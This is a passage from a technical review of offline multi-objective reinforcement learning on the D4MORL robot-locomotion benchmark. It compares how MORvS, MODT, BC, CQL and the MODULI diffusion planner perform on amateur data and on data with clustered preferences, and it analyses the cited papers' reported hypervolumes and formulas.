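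The separate gaits on Walker2d may also play a part. A network that minimises squared error learns the average of the actions it saw for similar inputs. Where two gaits meet on the front, recordings with nearly the same weights contain both, and averaging their actions can produce a bad gait even if both are good. Xu and colleagues had a related problem when they interpolated between their archived policies. Interpolation worked within a family, with errors below 1% on most tasks, but a user whose preference moved from one family to another needed a hard switch between policies.

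One difficulty with Hopper is that the whole front, from the highest jumper to the fastest runner, lies between running weights of 0.32 and 0.56, so a policy has to change its behaviour a lot in response to a small change in the weights. The recorded front on Swimmer covers a range more than three times as wide.

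## The same policies trained on amateur data

A network trained on expert recordings can do well by copying them. D4MORL's amateur recordings are a harder test because the robots in them often act badly, so a perfect copy would repeat their mistakes. Zhu and colleagues report that their policies approach or exceed the performance of the amateur behaviour policy. The scores support this on some tasks, but the most likely reason is that the networks average out the noise in the recorded actions, which doesn't require learning from returns.

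### The perturbation

At each step of an amateur trajectory, the robot either takes the expert's action or multiplies it by a random number:

$$a^{\text{amateur}}_t=\begin{cases}a^{\text{expert}}_t & \text{with probability } 0.35\\[2pt] u_t\,a^{\text{expert}}_t,\quad u_t\sim\mathrm{Unif}(0.35,\,1.65) & \text{with probability } 0.65.\end{cases}$$

The multiplier is always positive, so it weakens or strengthens a movement but never reverses it. For Swimmer, the perturbation is harsher, and in the 35% of steps that would otherwise keep the expert's action, the robot takes an action drawn uniformly from the whole action space. Zhu and colleagues did this to increase the variance and lower Swimmer's performance to an amateur level.

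One sentence in their appendix reverses the probabilities, giving the policies a 35% chance of being stochastic. The formula beneath it and the main text both put the chance of a perturbation at 65%. *FairDICE* (2025), which proposes a fairness-driven method for offline multi-objective learning, repeats the reversed figure, describing the amateur policy as an expert with a 35% chance of random scaling or uniform sampling.

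The noise increases energy use even when it does no other harm, because the action penalty grows with the square of the action. By the formula, the average squared multiplier is 1.09, so an amateur's action penalty is about 9% higher than the expert's would be in the same states. Noise also makes robots fall, which shortens episodes. Hopper's shorten the most, but the average length also drops from about 500 steps to 482 on HalfCheetah, 466 on Walker2d and 443 on three-objective Hopper. The amateur data contain fewer good examples too. Yang and colleagues count 52 non-dominated trajectories in Hopper's amateur data and 58 in Swimmer's, compared with 223 and 1,475 in the expert data.

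### Hypervolume on amateur data

The table gives each amateur score with the corresponding expert-data score in brackets. (Zhu and colleagues' amateur table has different units for Swimmer and Walker2d from their expert table. The units here are those in Yuan and colleagues' reprint, which are consistent.)

| Hypervolume, amateur (expert) | Behaviour policy | MORvS(P) | MODT(P) | BC(P) | CQL(P) |
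|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (×10⁶) | 5.61 (6.32) | 6.07 (6.41) | 5.92 (6.21) | 4.37 (4.88) | 5.62 (5.76) |
| HalfCheetah (×10⁶) | 5.68 (5.79) | 5.77 (5.78) | 5.69 (5.73) | 5.46 (5.54) | 5.54 (5.63) |
| Hopper (×10⁷) | 1.97 (2.09) | 1.76 (2.02) | 1.81 (2.00) | 1.35 (1.23) | 1.64 (0.33) |
| Three-objective Hopper (×10¹⁰) | 3.09 (3.73) | 2.77 (3.42) | 1.04 (3.38) | 2.42 (2.29) | 0.59 (0.78) |
| Swimmer (×10⁴) | 2.11 (3.25) | 2.79 (3.24) | 1.67 (3.15) | 2.82 (3.21) | 1.69 (3.22) |
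| Walker2d (×10⁶) | 4.99 (5.21) | 4.98 (5.14) | 3.10 (4.89) | 3.42 (3.74) | 1.78 (3.21) |

MORvS(P), the MLP, beats the amateur behaviour policy by 32% on Swimmer, 8% on Ant and 2% on HalfCheetah. It matches that policy on Walker2d and scores about 10% lower on both Hopper tasks. Its scores are almost the same on HalfCheetah as when it is trained on expert data, but 3% lower on Walker2d, 5% lower on Ant, and 13% to 19% lower on Swimmer and the Hopper tasks. No policy in the table trained on amateur data beats the expert behaviour policy.

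The transformer, MODT(P), is much less reliable. Its score is lower than on expert data by 37% on Walker2d, 47% on Swimmer and 69% on three-objective Hopper. On Walker2d its sparsity also rises from 9,900 to 1.64 million, which corresponds to a typical gap of nearly 1,300 points of return between neighbouring solutions. The energy return on that robot cannot exceed 2,500 points, so the front must consist of a few widely separated solutions. Removing the preference weights from the transformer's input raises its score from 3.10 to 3.76 on Walker2d and from 1.04 to 1.64 on three-objective Hopper, though the spread between seeds is large enough that the Walker2d difference could be chance.

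The behaviour policy's score is probably a demanding standard on the robots that fall. Amateur episodes on Hopper are 22% shorter than expert ones. If every return shrank by the same proportion, the hypervolume would drop by 40%, to about 1.26, but the reported hypervolume drops by only 6%. Either the score mostly reflects the luckier episodes, or the falls happen mostly with reference policies that contribute little to the front. MORvS(P) may therefore do better than a typical Hopper recording, even though its score of 1.76 is below the behaviour policy's 1.97.

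### Averaging out the noise

Squared-error training, which all of these networks except CQL(P) use, pulls a network towards the average recorded action. Outside Swimmer, the multiplier averages 1, so the formula implies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[a^{\text{amateur}}\mid s,\omega\big]=0.35\,a^{\text{expert}}+0.65\cdot 1\cdot a^{\text{expert}}=a^{\text{expert}} .$$

A network that fits the amateur data well should therefore tend to output the expert's own action. The data almost certainly contains no complete expert trajectory, since the chance of 500 consecutive unperturbed steps is about $10^{-228}$. But the network can learn the expert's actions without one, because the perturbations cancel over many recordings of similar states.

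On Swimmer, the random actions average zero if the action range is symmetric, so the average action is $0.65\,a^{\text{expert}}$. The network should learn the expert's stroke at about two thirds of its strength, which would make it swim more slowly but save energy. The recorded amateurs do badly on both objectives. If Swimmer's two action components run from −1 to 1, a random action lowers the energy reward by 0.1 on average, from a maximum of 0.3 per step. Even an expert that otherwise stayed still would lose about 12% of its energy return to the random actions. This could explain why the largest improvement over the data occurs on Swimmer.

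These calculations use only the published formula, and three things could upset them.

- **Clipping.** A simulator may cut off actions that exceed the robot's limits. If the dataset stores the clipped actions, an expert action already at the limit averages 0.89 of its original strength instead of 1.
- **Changed states.** A perturbed robot reaches states that the expert rarely visits. The recordings then show how the expert tries to recover, which may help an imitator, but the expert may itself act poorly there.
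- **Selection by return.** MODT(P) and MORvS(P) receive a target return, so they average only over actions that preceded similar returns. One action among 500 usually changes the return very little, but an action just before a fall can change it a great deal.

BC(P) is a useful check because it receives no target return and so avoids the problem of selection. When it moves from expert to amateur data, its hypervolume rises by 10% on Hopper and 6% on three-objective Hopper, while the behaviour policy's falls by 6% and 17% respectively. These gains are small relative to the reported errors, but they suggest that the noise doesn't harm BC(P) on Hopper. On Swimmer, BC(P) loses 12% while the behaviour policy loses 35%. Its score of 2.82 there is slightly above MORvS(P)'s 2.79 and 34% above the behaviour policy's, which is the largest improvement over the data in the table and was achieved without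 a target return.

The averaging explanation fits less well in other environments. On Ant, BC(P) loses 10%, about as much as the behaviour policy, although averaging should have made its loss smaller. It loses 9% on Walker2d, where the errors are too large to conclude much. Averaging also doesn't explain why MORvS(P) gets worse on Hopper when BC(P) does not, so the target return may be part of the problem there.

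### Target returns from expert data

For the amateur runs, Zhu and colleagues kept the target-return regression they had fitted to expert data. They reasoned that a regression on poor data can easily set targets below what is achievable.

So the scores of MODT(P) and MORvS(P) in the table don't come from amateur data alone. With two objectives, the regression contributes only four numbers, a slope and an intercept for each. But these numbers provide the policy with a good target return at each preference, which someone with only amateur recordings wouldn't know. BC(P) and CQL(P) don't use a target, so they don't get this help, and the comparison with them is slightly unfair.

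The expert targets could also hurt performance. They may be returns that few amateur trajectories reached, so the network has little data on how to act when given them. The effect would be worst on Hopper, where a low recorded return often means that the robot fell, whatever trade-off it was pursuing.

Zhu and colleagues say that fitting the regression to the best trajectories for each preference easily achieves a similar result in practice. Yuan and colleagues' diffusion planner gives some support to the idea that expert targets are unnecessary. When it scaled its targets by the best returns of recorded trajectories with similar weights, it scored 1.98 on amateur Hopper and 5.03 on amateur Walker2d, slightly above the behaviour policy on both. Scaling by a predictor trained on the amateur data lowered those scores by only about 2%.

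### When a target return can improve on the data

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such methods can achieve in theory. With unlimited data, a policy that receives the state $s$ and a target return $g$ chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g\mid s,a)}{P_\beta(g\mid s)},$$

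where $\beta$ is the behaviour policy and $P_\beta$ the probability of a return in its recordings. The policy takes the recorded actions and gives more weight to those that tended to precede the target. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the same formula for vector returns and notes that one can address multi-objective problems by setting the vector to the desired value.

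For example, suppose a good action earns a reward of 1 nine times out of ten and a bad action earns it one time in ten. The recorded agent chose the good action only 10% of the time, so its average reward was 0.18. Half of its successes followed the good action ($0.1\times0.9$) and half were lucky results of the bad one ($0.9\times0.1$). A policy with a target of 1 therefore chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5. That is much better than the data but well below the 0.9 it would earn by always choosing the good action.

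Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the policy comes close to its target under three conditions. At least a share $\alpha$ of the trajectories from each starting state must reach the target return. The environment must be nearly deterministic, so that a transition or reward departs from its usual value with probability at most $\epsilon$. The target must also fall by exactly the reward received at each step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an episode has $H$ steps, then

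$$\text{target}-\text{expected return}\;\le\;\epsilon\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\Big)H^2 .$$

This bound is very sensitive to randomness. With $\epsilon=0.001$, $\alpha=0.1$ and 500 steps, the right-hand side is 3,000, although the return cannot exceed 500. When $\epsilon$ is zero, the gap disappears.

Two of these conditions hold well for the amateur data. The simulators are almost deterministic, and the perturbations don't change this because D4MORL records the action the robot actually took. MODT(P) and MORvS(P) also subtract each reward from the target. Return coverage is weaker because, with several objectives, a trajectory has to reach the target on all of them at once. With a limited dataset, the theoretical error grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$.

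Brandfonbrener and colleagues demonstrated the coverage problem with a point moving on a plane. The point earned 1 inside a goal region and −1 in a ring around it, and the data came from a random walk. Walks that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring, so positive returns were very rare in the data. Neither RvS nor the Decision Transformer, the single-objective methods behind MORvS(P) and MODT(P), learned to earn a positive return. When the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal, return-conditioned methods performed well. D4MORL also gives rewards at every step, and its amateurs are mostly competent, which is close to the situation where Brandfonbrener and colleagues found these methods most useful.

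The paper concludes that the best trajectories in the dataset fundamentally limit return-conditioned learning. The averaging described above is a partial exception, because the theory concerns a policy that reproduces the distribution of recorded actions, including their noise. D4MORL's networks instead output a single average action, so they can act with less noise than any recorded robot did.

### Joining parts of different trajectories

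In the amateur data, one Hopper run may go well until a fall near the end, while another stumbles early and finishes strongly. An ideal learner would combine the first run's start with the second run's finish, which researchers call stitching.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a small example where return conditioning cannot do this. In some recordings, the agent starts at A, chooses randomly between two first moves, always makes the wrong move if it reaches junction C, and always earns 0. In the others, it starts at B, makes the right move at C and earns 1. The data contain every move needed to get from A to the reward, but no recording that starts at A earns 1, so the policy has nothing to imitate when it starts there with a target of 1. With a target of 0, it picks the correct first move only half the time and then repeats the mistake at C.

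In a similar experiment, RvS almost matched methods based on dynamic programming, which estimate an action's value from that of the state it leads to. The Decision Transformer, which takes the history as input, failed completely because every history from the starting region in the data continued away from the goal. RvS also failed after the researchers added distracting trajectories that began in the starting region. It had succeeded earlier because the most common behaviour happened to lead to useful states, and the target had not helped it choose the first moves.

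A dependence on history could also explain some of MODT(P)'s poor results on amateur data, but not all of them, because BC(P) receives a history of the same length and does far better than MODT(P) on Swimmer and three-objective Hopper.

Dynamic programming can in principle stitch trajectories together, yet CQL(P), which uses it, scores below MORvS(P) on all six amateur tasks. Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that deep dynamic programming algorithms are often unstable. The weakness may also be specific to CQL(P), since *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* reports that its value-based method is competitive with or better than Zhu and colleagues' policies on D4MORL.

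Later work tries to add stitching to return conditioning. In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe three earlier attempts. QDT replaces the recorded returns with estimates from Q-learning, the Elastic Decision Transformer shortens its history when the past is unhelpful, and Reinformer predicts the best return available in the data. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) also tries to add stitching, and tests its method on goal-reaching tasks and simulated ant mazes.

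Liu and colleagues drop the requirement that the target fall by each reward received. At every step, their method sets the target to the highest return-to-go recorded from the current state, even if it comes from a different trajectory. In the example above, the target would switch to 1 at C and the policy would make the right move. However, the target would still not steer a policy that started at A toward C, because every recorded return from A is 0. Liu and colleagues prove that their policy is at least as good as any that follows the old rule, and that a version which looks further ahead can find the best policy the data support.

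Their proofs and tests cover only a single reward. With several objectives, a state may have recorded returns-to-go of (3, 5) and (5, 3), and neither is better without preference weights. One could choose the return with the highest weighted sum, but D4MORL's weights describe shares of the total return, so the chosen return might not match the behaviour labelled with those weights in the data.

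## Training data clustered around balanced preferences

All the results so far come from recordings whose preference weights cover the achievable range evenly. Recordings made for other purposes would probably be less even, because most operators choose a compromise rather than an extreme. To test this kind of data, Zhu and colleagues recorded each robot under three distributions of weights, which they call high, medium and low entropy. They expected lower-entropy data to be harder to learn from. They published results for the two clustered distributions (medium and low entropy) on only one robot, HalfCheetah.

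### How the weights are drawn

Entropy here measures how widely the weights spread. The earlier experiments used high-entropy weights. To sample these, Zhu and colleagues draw one number per objective from an exponential distribution and divide each by their sum, which makes all combinations of weights equally likely. They then discard the combinations they consider unachievable for the robot.

The other two distributions use the Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of positive numbers that sum to 1. It has one parameter $\alpha_i$ for each objective, and the appendix draws these parameters at random too:

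$$\text{medium: }\alpha_i\sim\mathrm{Unif}(0,\,10^6),\qquad \text{low: }\alpha_i\sim\mathrm{Unif}\big(\tfrac13\cdot10^6,\ \tfrac23\cdot10^6\big).$$

With two objectives, the first weight has mean $m=\alpha_1/(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{m(1-m)/(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+1)}$. If both parameters are 500,000, the standard deviation is 0.0005. The parameters are so large that each draw nearly equals $m$, and almost all the variation in the weight comes from the choice of parameters.

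For low-entropy data, the most unequal ratio pairs the smallest parameter with the largest, which gives a weight of 1/3 or 2/3. Nearly all the weights therefore lie between those two values. A medium-entropy parameter can be close to zero, so the medium-entropy weights span the whole range from 0 to 1. For weights $w$ up to one half, with $r=w/(1-w)$, the share of draws below $w$ is

$$P_{\text{medium}}(\omega_1\le w)=\frac{r}{2},\qquad P_{\text{low}}(\omega_1\le w)=\frac{(2r-1)^2}{2r}\ \text{ for } w\ge\tfrac13,$$

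and the upper half mirrors the lower.

| Distribution | Range of weights | Outside 1/3 to 2/3 | Between 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High entropy | 0 to 1 | 67% | 20% |
| Medium entropy | 0 to 1 | 50% | 33% |
| Low entropy | 1/3 to 2/3 | almost none | 83% |

This calculation follows the appendix formula and ignores the excluded preferences. With three objectives, the same formula keeps each low-entropy weight between 0.2 and 0.5, and it can produce only a tenth of all possible weight combinations.

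The paper's main text gives the medium-entropy distribution large parameters and the low-entropy distribution small ones, but in the appendix the parameters average 500,000 for both, and only their spread differs. Small Dirichlet parameters would also have the wrong effect, since values below 1 push the weights towards the extremes.

For three objectives, Zhu and colleagues estimated entropies of −0.2, −0.35 and −1.54 from 50,000 samples, using an estimator that works on one variable at a time. These estimates support the appendix, whose formula gives entropies of about −0.19, −0.35 and −1.53 for a single weight.

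### What the low-entropy data omit on each robot

The excluded preferences matter a great deal because the robots' achievable ranges differ so much. The next table compares the low-entropy limits with the ranges Yang and colleagues list for D4MORL, assuming these ranges apply to all three distributions.

| Robot | Share of the achievable range between 1/3 and 2/3 | First-objective weights missing from low-entropy data |
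|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 95% | 0.32–0.33 |
| Ant | 72% | 0.24–0.33 and 0.67–0.70 |
| HalfCheetah | 64% | 0.17–0.33 |
| Walker2d | 58% | 0.17–0.33 and 0.67–0.74 |
| Swimmer | 40% | 0.08–0.33 and 0.67–0.91 |

On Hopper, low-entropy sampling removes almost none of the range of trade-offs and mainly changes how many recordings each trade-off gets. On Swimmer, it removes most of the range. On HalfCheetah, it removes only the slow, energy-saving end, because the fastest policies have an estimated speed weight of about 0.62, which is still within the sampling limits.

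Medium-entropy sampling doesn't exclude any preferences. On HalfCheetah, about 25% of the medium-entropy trajectories, or more than 12,000, should have a speed weight below 1/3, compared with 36% under uniform sampling. Zhu and colleagues introduced the distributions to test policies on preferences not seen in training, but with two objectives, only the low-entropy data allow that test.

### The HalfCheetah test

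The test uses amateur data. The table gives hypervolume in millions, averaged over three seeds. The last three columns are for networks that don't take preference weights as input.

| Amateur data | Behaviour policy | MODT(P) | MORvS(P) | BC(P) | MODT | MORvS | BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High entropy | 5.68 | 5.69 | 5.77 | 5.46 | 5.54 | 4.66 | 2.92 |
| Medium entropy | 5.69 | 5.68 | 5.77 | 5.44 | 5.61 | 4.67 | 3.21 |
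| Low entropy | 4.21 | 4.86 | 4.80 | 4.75 | 4.72 | 4.39 | 4.05 |

Zhu and colleagues write that both expert and amateur performance are worse on the low-entropy dataset, but their table has no expert rows. It also leaves out CQL(P).

The medium-entropy scores are almost the same as with uniform sampling, as expected if the data cover the same range. With low-entropy data, the transformer MODT(P) scores 15% lower than with full coverage, and the MLP policy MORvS(P) scores 17% lower. The transformer's small lead over the MLP is about the size of the combined standard error, so it isn't evidence that transformers handle clustered data better.

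Both policies still beat the behaviour policy, by 15% and 14%, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign of how effective their policies are. But BC(P), which imitates the recordings without a target return, beats it by 13%, so most of the advantage doesn't depend on setting a high target return.

BC without weights probably gives the most informative score. This network has no input for the user's preference, so it behaves the same way for every user, apart from small differences caused by random starting conditions. It still reaches 96% of the behaviour policy's hypervolume and 83% of MODT(P)'s. Nearly all the recordings in the clustered data show similar compromises, so their average is a reasonable compromise too. With uniform data the network scores only 2.92, presumably because it averages the actions of very different gaits.

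### Why the behaviour policy's score is surprisingly low

The behaviour policy's hypervolume falls from 5.68 to 4.21 million. Losing the slow end of the front should not cost this much.

In D4MORL, a speed weight below 1/3 means that the policy's speed return is less than half its energy return. HalfCheetah's returns cannot exceed 2,500, so the speed returns of the missing policies are at most 1,250. Let $E$ be the highest energy return among the policies that remain, in thousands of points, and $H$ their hypervolume in millions, measured from a reference point of zero. The missing policies can add only a strip that is at most 1.25 wide and $2.5-E$ high, and the remaining policies cover at most $2.5E$. Therefore

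$$H\ \ge\ 5.68-1.25\,(2.5-E)\quad\text{and}\quad E\ \ge\ \frac{H}{2.5},\qquad\text{which together give } H\ \ge\ 5.11 .$$

The reported score is 0.9 million below this minimum. The calculation assumes that the proportions of speed and energy return in the amateur recordings roughly match their labels. Perturbed actions could shift those proportions, but they lower HalfCheetah's full-coverage score by only 2%, so a large shift seems unlikely. Yuan and colleagues' diffusion planner also lost very little hypervolume on this robot when the two ends of the preference range were missing.

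One possible explanation is that the HalfCheetah dataset is more tightly clustered than the formula implies. A single policy with a return of 2,052 on each objective would have a hypervolume of 4.21 million, so the behaviour policy's score could come from a very narrow group of policies. An error in that score would not by itself explain why the trained networks also got much worse. Whatever the cause, the drop of 15% to 17% is not a reliable estimate of what a policy loses when the outer preferences are missing.

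### Beating the data without recovering the front

A policy can exceed the hypervolume of a narrow dataset by getting higher returns at the trade-offs in the data or by producing new trade-offs, but only new trade-offs recover more of the front's range.

In the five-policy example, low-entropy weights would select the three middle policies, which have a hypervolume of 61, compared with 66 for all five. If a network learned the same three trade-offs but got 5% more return on both objectives, its hypervolume would be 67.3, higher than the full front's. But its speeds would span only 4.2 units instead of 7.5, because it would not have learned to stand still or sprint.

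The same could be true of the HalfCheetah policies. Hypervolume with two objectives multiplies two returns, so MODT(P)'s 15% advantage could come from returns 7% higher on both objectives, without any new trade-offs. Averaging out the noise in the recorded actions is unlikely to account for all of this advantage, because with uniform data from the same robot, MODT(P) beats the amateur behaviour policy by only 0.2% and MORvS(P) beats it by only 1.6%.

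Some extrapolation is therefore plausible. Only about 145 of the 501 test settings lie within the range that the low-entropy formula allows on HalfCheetah. At a speed weight of 0.2, a network might continue the trend in its data and make the robot run more slowly than any recorded one, or it might repeat the slowest behaviour in the data. Plots of the returns at each setting would show which happened, but Zhu and colleagues published such plots only for policies trained on high-entropy data. They also did not report sparsity for the low-entropy test.

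Zhu and colleagues derived the target returns from expert data but did not specify that data's preference distribution. If they used the high-entropy recordings, the targets would give the policies returns to aim for at preferences missing from their own training data. This would probably have little effect on hypervolume, since BC(P) uses no targets and scores only 1% to 2% lower. The effect could be larger for individual users, because the target affects which trade-off the robot attempts.

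The full-coverage behaviour policy is a more useful comparison for judging recovery. Clustering lowers the behaviour policy's hypervolume by 1.47 million, and MODT(P) closes 0.65 million of that gap, or 44%. MORvS(P) closes 40% and BC(P) 37%. Even these percentages may overstate how much of the missing range the policies recovered, because they also include better returns on trade-offs the training data already covered.

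### One robot out of six

HalfCheetah is a poor choice for the only test because its scores are the worst at separating good policies from mediocre ones. It also loses only one end of its range, whereas Swimmer, Walker2d and Ant would lose part of both ends. The result shows that clustered data can hurt a policy that does very well with full coverage. But it is weak evidence of how large the loss would be on another robot, or of whether the MLP would keep the advantage it has over the transformer on most of the other amateur datasets.

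Swimmer would be the hardest two-objective test, since its low-entropy data should cover only 40% of the achievable range of preferences. Hopper's low-entropy data would include nearly every achievable preference, so any loss there would come mostly from having few recordings near the ends of that range. Comparing the two robots could help separate the effect of missing preferences from the effect of rare ones, although their other differences would complicate the comparison.

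Results on the low-entropy data for these robots are hard to find. Zhu and colleagues report scores for 14 of D4MORL's 36 datasets: the twelve with uniform weights and the two clustered amateur sets for HalfCheetah. *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* uses the uniform data for its comparison. *FairDICE* describes D4MORL's weights as uniform over every possible combination, which leaves out the clustered datasets and the excluded preferences. To study missing preferences, Yuan and colleagues instead made the Shattered and Narrow datasets by removing trajectories from D4MORL, and Yang and colleagues reused that design.

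Limited availability may be part of the reason. According to the notes with their code, Zhu and colleagues host only the datasets used in their experiments, because of storage limits. Researchers who want to train on low-entropy data from Swimmer or Hopper have to download the original policies and record the trajectories themselves.

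## A diffusion planner trained on the full range of preferences

MODT(P) and MORvS(P) predict actions by minimising squared error, so they average over whatever the recorded robots did in similar situations. Yuan and colleagues argue that such policies aren't expressive enough to reproduce every trade-off in D4MORL, even when the training data contain all of them. Their method, MODULI, uses a diffusion model to generate a short sequence of future states, then works out which action leads to the first of them. Twelve of the expert and amateur datasets are complete, meaning that no preferences have been removed. On eleven of these, MODULI's hypervolume is above the behaviour policy's or less than 1% below it. However, MODULI also sets the target return in a new way, and the paper's ablation suggests that the target matters at least as much as the diffusion model.

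### From noise to an action

A diffusion model learns to undo the gradual corruption of data by noise. Yuan and colleagues take a run of consecutive states from a recorded trajectory, add random noise $\epsilon$ to it and train a network $\epsilon_\theta$ to predict that noise:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x^t,t,\omega,g)-\epsilon\rVert_2^2\big].$$

Here $x^t$ is the noisy sequence, $t$ is its noise level, $\omega$ is the vector of preference weights and $g$ is the scaled return of the trajectory. The trained network can turn pure noise into a plausible sequence of states by removing the predicted noise a little at a time. MODULI repeats four steps at every moment of the episode to control a robot.

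1. It puts the robot's current state at the start of the sequence and fills the rest with random noise.
2. It removes the noise in ten rounds, guided by the user's weights and a target return.
3. It passes the current state and the next state in the finished sequence to an inverse dynamics model. This is a small MLP that has learned from the recordings which action takes the robot from one state to another.
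4. The robot carries out that action, and the planner discards the rest of the sequence.

In the second step, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the condition $c$ (the weights and return) and once without it. Classifier-free guidance exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

$$\tilde\epsilon=w\,\epsilon_\theta(x^t,t,c)+(1-w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x^t,t).$$

With $w=1.5$, the value Yuan and colleagues use, predictions of 0.4 with the condition and 0.2 without it combine to 0.5. The network can make both predictions because training blanks out the condition at random.

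The paper is inconsistent about what the second prediction leaves out. In the description of training, the second prediction keeps the preference weights and drops only the return, so guidance would push the robot towards higher returns. In the pseudocode it drops both, so guidance would also push the robot towards the requested trade-off. The pseudocode also has a stronger guidance formula, which would give 0.7 for the same two predictions.

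Yuan and colleagues weight errors in the next state ten times as heavily as other errors in training, because the robot uses only that state. The sequence is 32 states long for Hopper and Walker2d but four for Ant, HalfCheetah and Swimmer. On those three robots, MODULI hardly plans ahead, and the preference weights and target return have to guide it much as they guide the MLP.

A diffusion model can generate one of several recorded movements, whereas a network trained with squared error predicts their average. This could help on Walker2d, where the experts use several separate gaits.

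### Three ways to scale the return

Yuan and colleagues scale the returns so that a user can always request a value of 1 on every objective. They tested three scaling methods.

Global scaling uses the lowest and highest returns in the whole dataset. A target of 1 on every objective is then unattainable because the objectives conflict.

Predicted scaling divides each return by the best return that a small network predicts for the same weights. This network learns from the non-dominated trajectories in the dataset.

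Neighbourhood scaling needs no extra network. For each trajectory $\tau$, it collects the trajectories with nearly the same preference weights,

$$\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(\tau)=\{\tau' : \lVert\omega_{\tau'}-\omega_\tau\rVert\le\epsilon\},$$

and scales the return by the lowest and highest values in that group:

$$\tilde g_\tau=\frac{g_\tau-\min g_{\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(\tau)}}{\max g_{\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(\tau)}-\min g_{\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(\tau)}} .$$

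The $\epsilon$ in these formulas is a fixed distance, 0.001 for two objectives and 0.003 for three, and is unrelated to the noise. If the recordings are spread evenly over the achievable weights, a neighbourhood contains about 290 of the 50,000 trajectories on Hopper and about 85 on Swimmer.

The next table applies global and neighbourhood scaling to six invented recordings (three compromises and three sprints). In this example, returns in the whole dataset range from 2 to 9.5 for speed and from 1.2 to 10 for energy.

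| Speed weight | Returns (speed, energy) | Global scaling | Neighbourhood scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | (6, 7.5) | (0.53, 0.72) | (1, 1) |
| 0.44 | (5.5, 7.3) | (0.47, 0.69) | (0.5, 0.8) |
| 0.44 | (5, 6.5) | (0.40, 0.60) | (0, 0) |
| 0.83 | (9.5, 2) | (1, 0.09) | (1, 0.8) |
| 0.83 | (9.3, 2.2) | (0.97, 0.11) | (0.8, 1) |
| 0.83 | (8.5, 1.2) | (0.87, 0) | (0, 0) |

With neighbourhood scaling, a target of (1, 1) means "as good as the best recordings with these weights". The first compromise meets this target exactly, and two of the sprints come close. With global scaling, no recording in the table is near (1, 1). Predicted scaling would also put the best compromise at (1, 1) if its predictions were correct, but it would put the worst at (0.83, 0.87), so it separates good recordings from bad ones less sharply.

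The user doesn't have to know which returns are achievable, because the target stays at 1 throughout the episode for all weights. Neighbourhood scaling also uses only the dataset at hand, whereas Zhu and colleagues took the targets for their amateur policies from expert data.

### Results on the complete datasets

The table compares MODULI's hypervolume with that of the behaviour policy and MORvS(P), the strongest of the 2023 policies on most tasks.

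| Hypervolume | Expert: behaviour policy | Expert: MORvS(P) | Expert: MODULI | Amateur: behaviour policy | Amateur: MORvS(P) | Amateur: MODULI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (×10⁶) | 6.32 | 6.41 | 6.39 | 5.61 | 6.07 | 6.08 |
| HalfCheetah (×10⁶) | 5.79 | 5.78 | 5.79 | 5.68 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Hopper (×10⁷) | 2.09 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Three-objective Hopper (×10¹⁰) | 3.73 | 3.42 | 3.57 | 3.09 | 2.77 | 3.33 |
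| Swimmer (×10⁴) | 3.25 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 2.11 | 2.79 | 3.20 |
| Walker2d (×10⁶) | 5.21 | 5.14 | 5.20 | 4.99 | 4.98 | 5.06 |

On expert data with two objectives, the MLP left little room for improvement, and MODULI's largest gain is 3%, on Hopper. On three-objective Hopper, MODULI recovers 96% of the behaviour policy's hypervolume, compared with 92% for the MLP.

The gains on amateur data are larger. MODULI beats the amateur behaviour policy on all six tasks, and it beats the MLP by 14% on Hopper, 15% on Swimmer and 20% on three-objective Hopper. On Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, MODULI and the MLP are within 2% of each other.

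Sparsity improves much more than hypervolume. On expert Hopper, it falls from 303,000 for the MLP to 9,000 for MODULI, so the typical gap between neighboring solutions shrinks from 550 to 95 points of return. It falls by similar factors on expert Walker2d and three-objective Hopper. If a front keeps its length and its solutions are evenly spaced, sparsity varies inversely with the square of the number of solutions, so a 34-fold drop would mean about six times as many non-dominated solutions. Plausibly, far fewer of the 501 weight settings produce a dominated result with MODULI.

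Yuan and colleagues report that MODULI has the densest fronts overall, but there are three exceptions. CQL(P) has lower sparsity than MODULI on expert Ant, and MORvS(P) has marginally lower sparsity on expert Swimmer. On amateur Swimmer, MODULI's sparsity of 9.5 is the highest of the five methods. According to *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), sparsity can mislead when a method finds a larger hypervolume, because its solutions spread out more. A sparsity of 9.5 is also small, since it corresponds to a gap of about 3 points on a robot whose energy return can reach 150.

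MODULI's most impressive result is on Amateur Swimmer, where it scores 3.20, 52% above the policy that produced the data and only 2% below the expert behaviour policy. Selecting the best recordings can't explain this, because even the luckiest 1% of episodes should each contain about 150 random actions. MODULI doesn't have to average these actions with the expert's, as squared-error networks do, and its sampling temperature of 0.5 favours typical sequences over unusual ones. It may therefore reproduce the expert's stroke at closer to full strength than those networks do, though Yuan and colleagues don't test this.

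### The comparison with older policies

Of the 48 hypervolumes that Yuan and colleagues list for the four older policies, 47 match those published in 2023 to the last digit. New training runs would be very unlikely to reproduce so many figures exactly. Yuan and colleagues write that they trained all the baselines with the official code. They must have done so for the datasets with missing preferences, but they probably copied the scores for the complete datasets. If so, any difference between their evaluation and that of Zhu and colleagues would affect the comparison.

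Only MORvS(P)'s score on expert Ant differs between the two papers, at 6.36 in the newer one and 6.41 in the original. MODULI scores 6.39, so it leads on Ant only against the newer figure.

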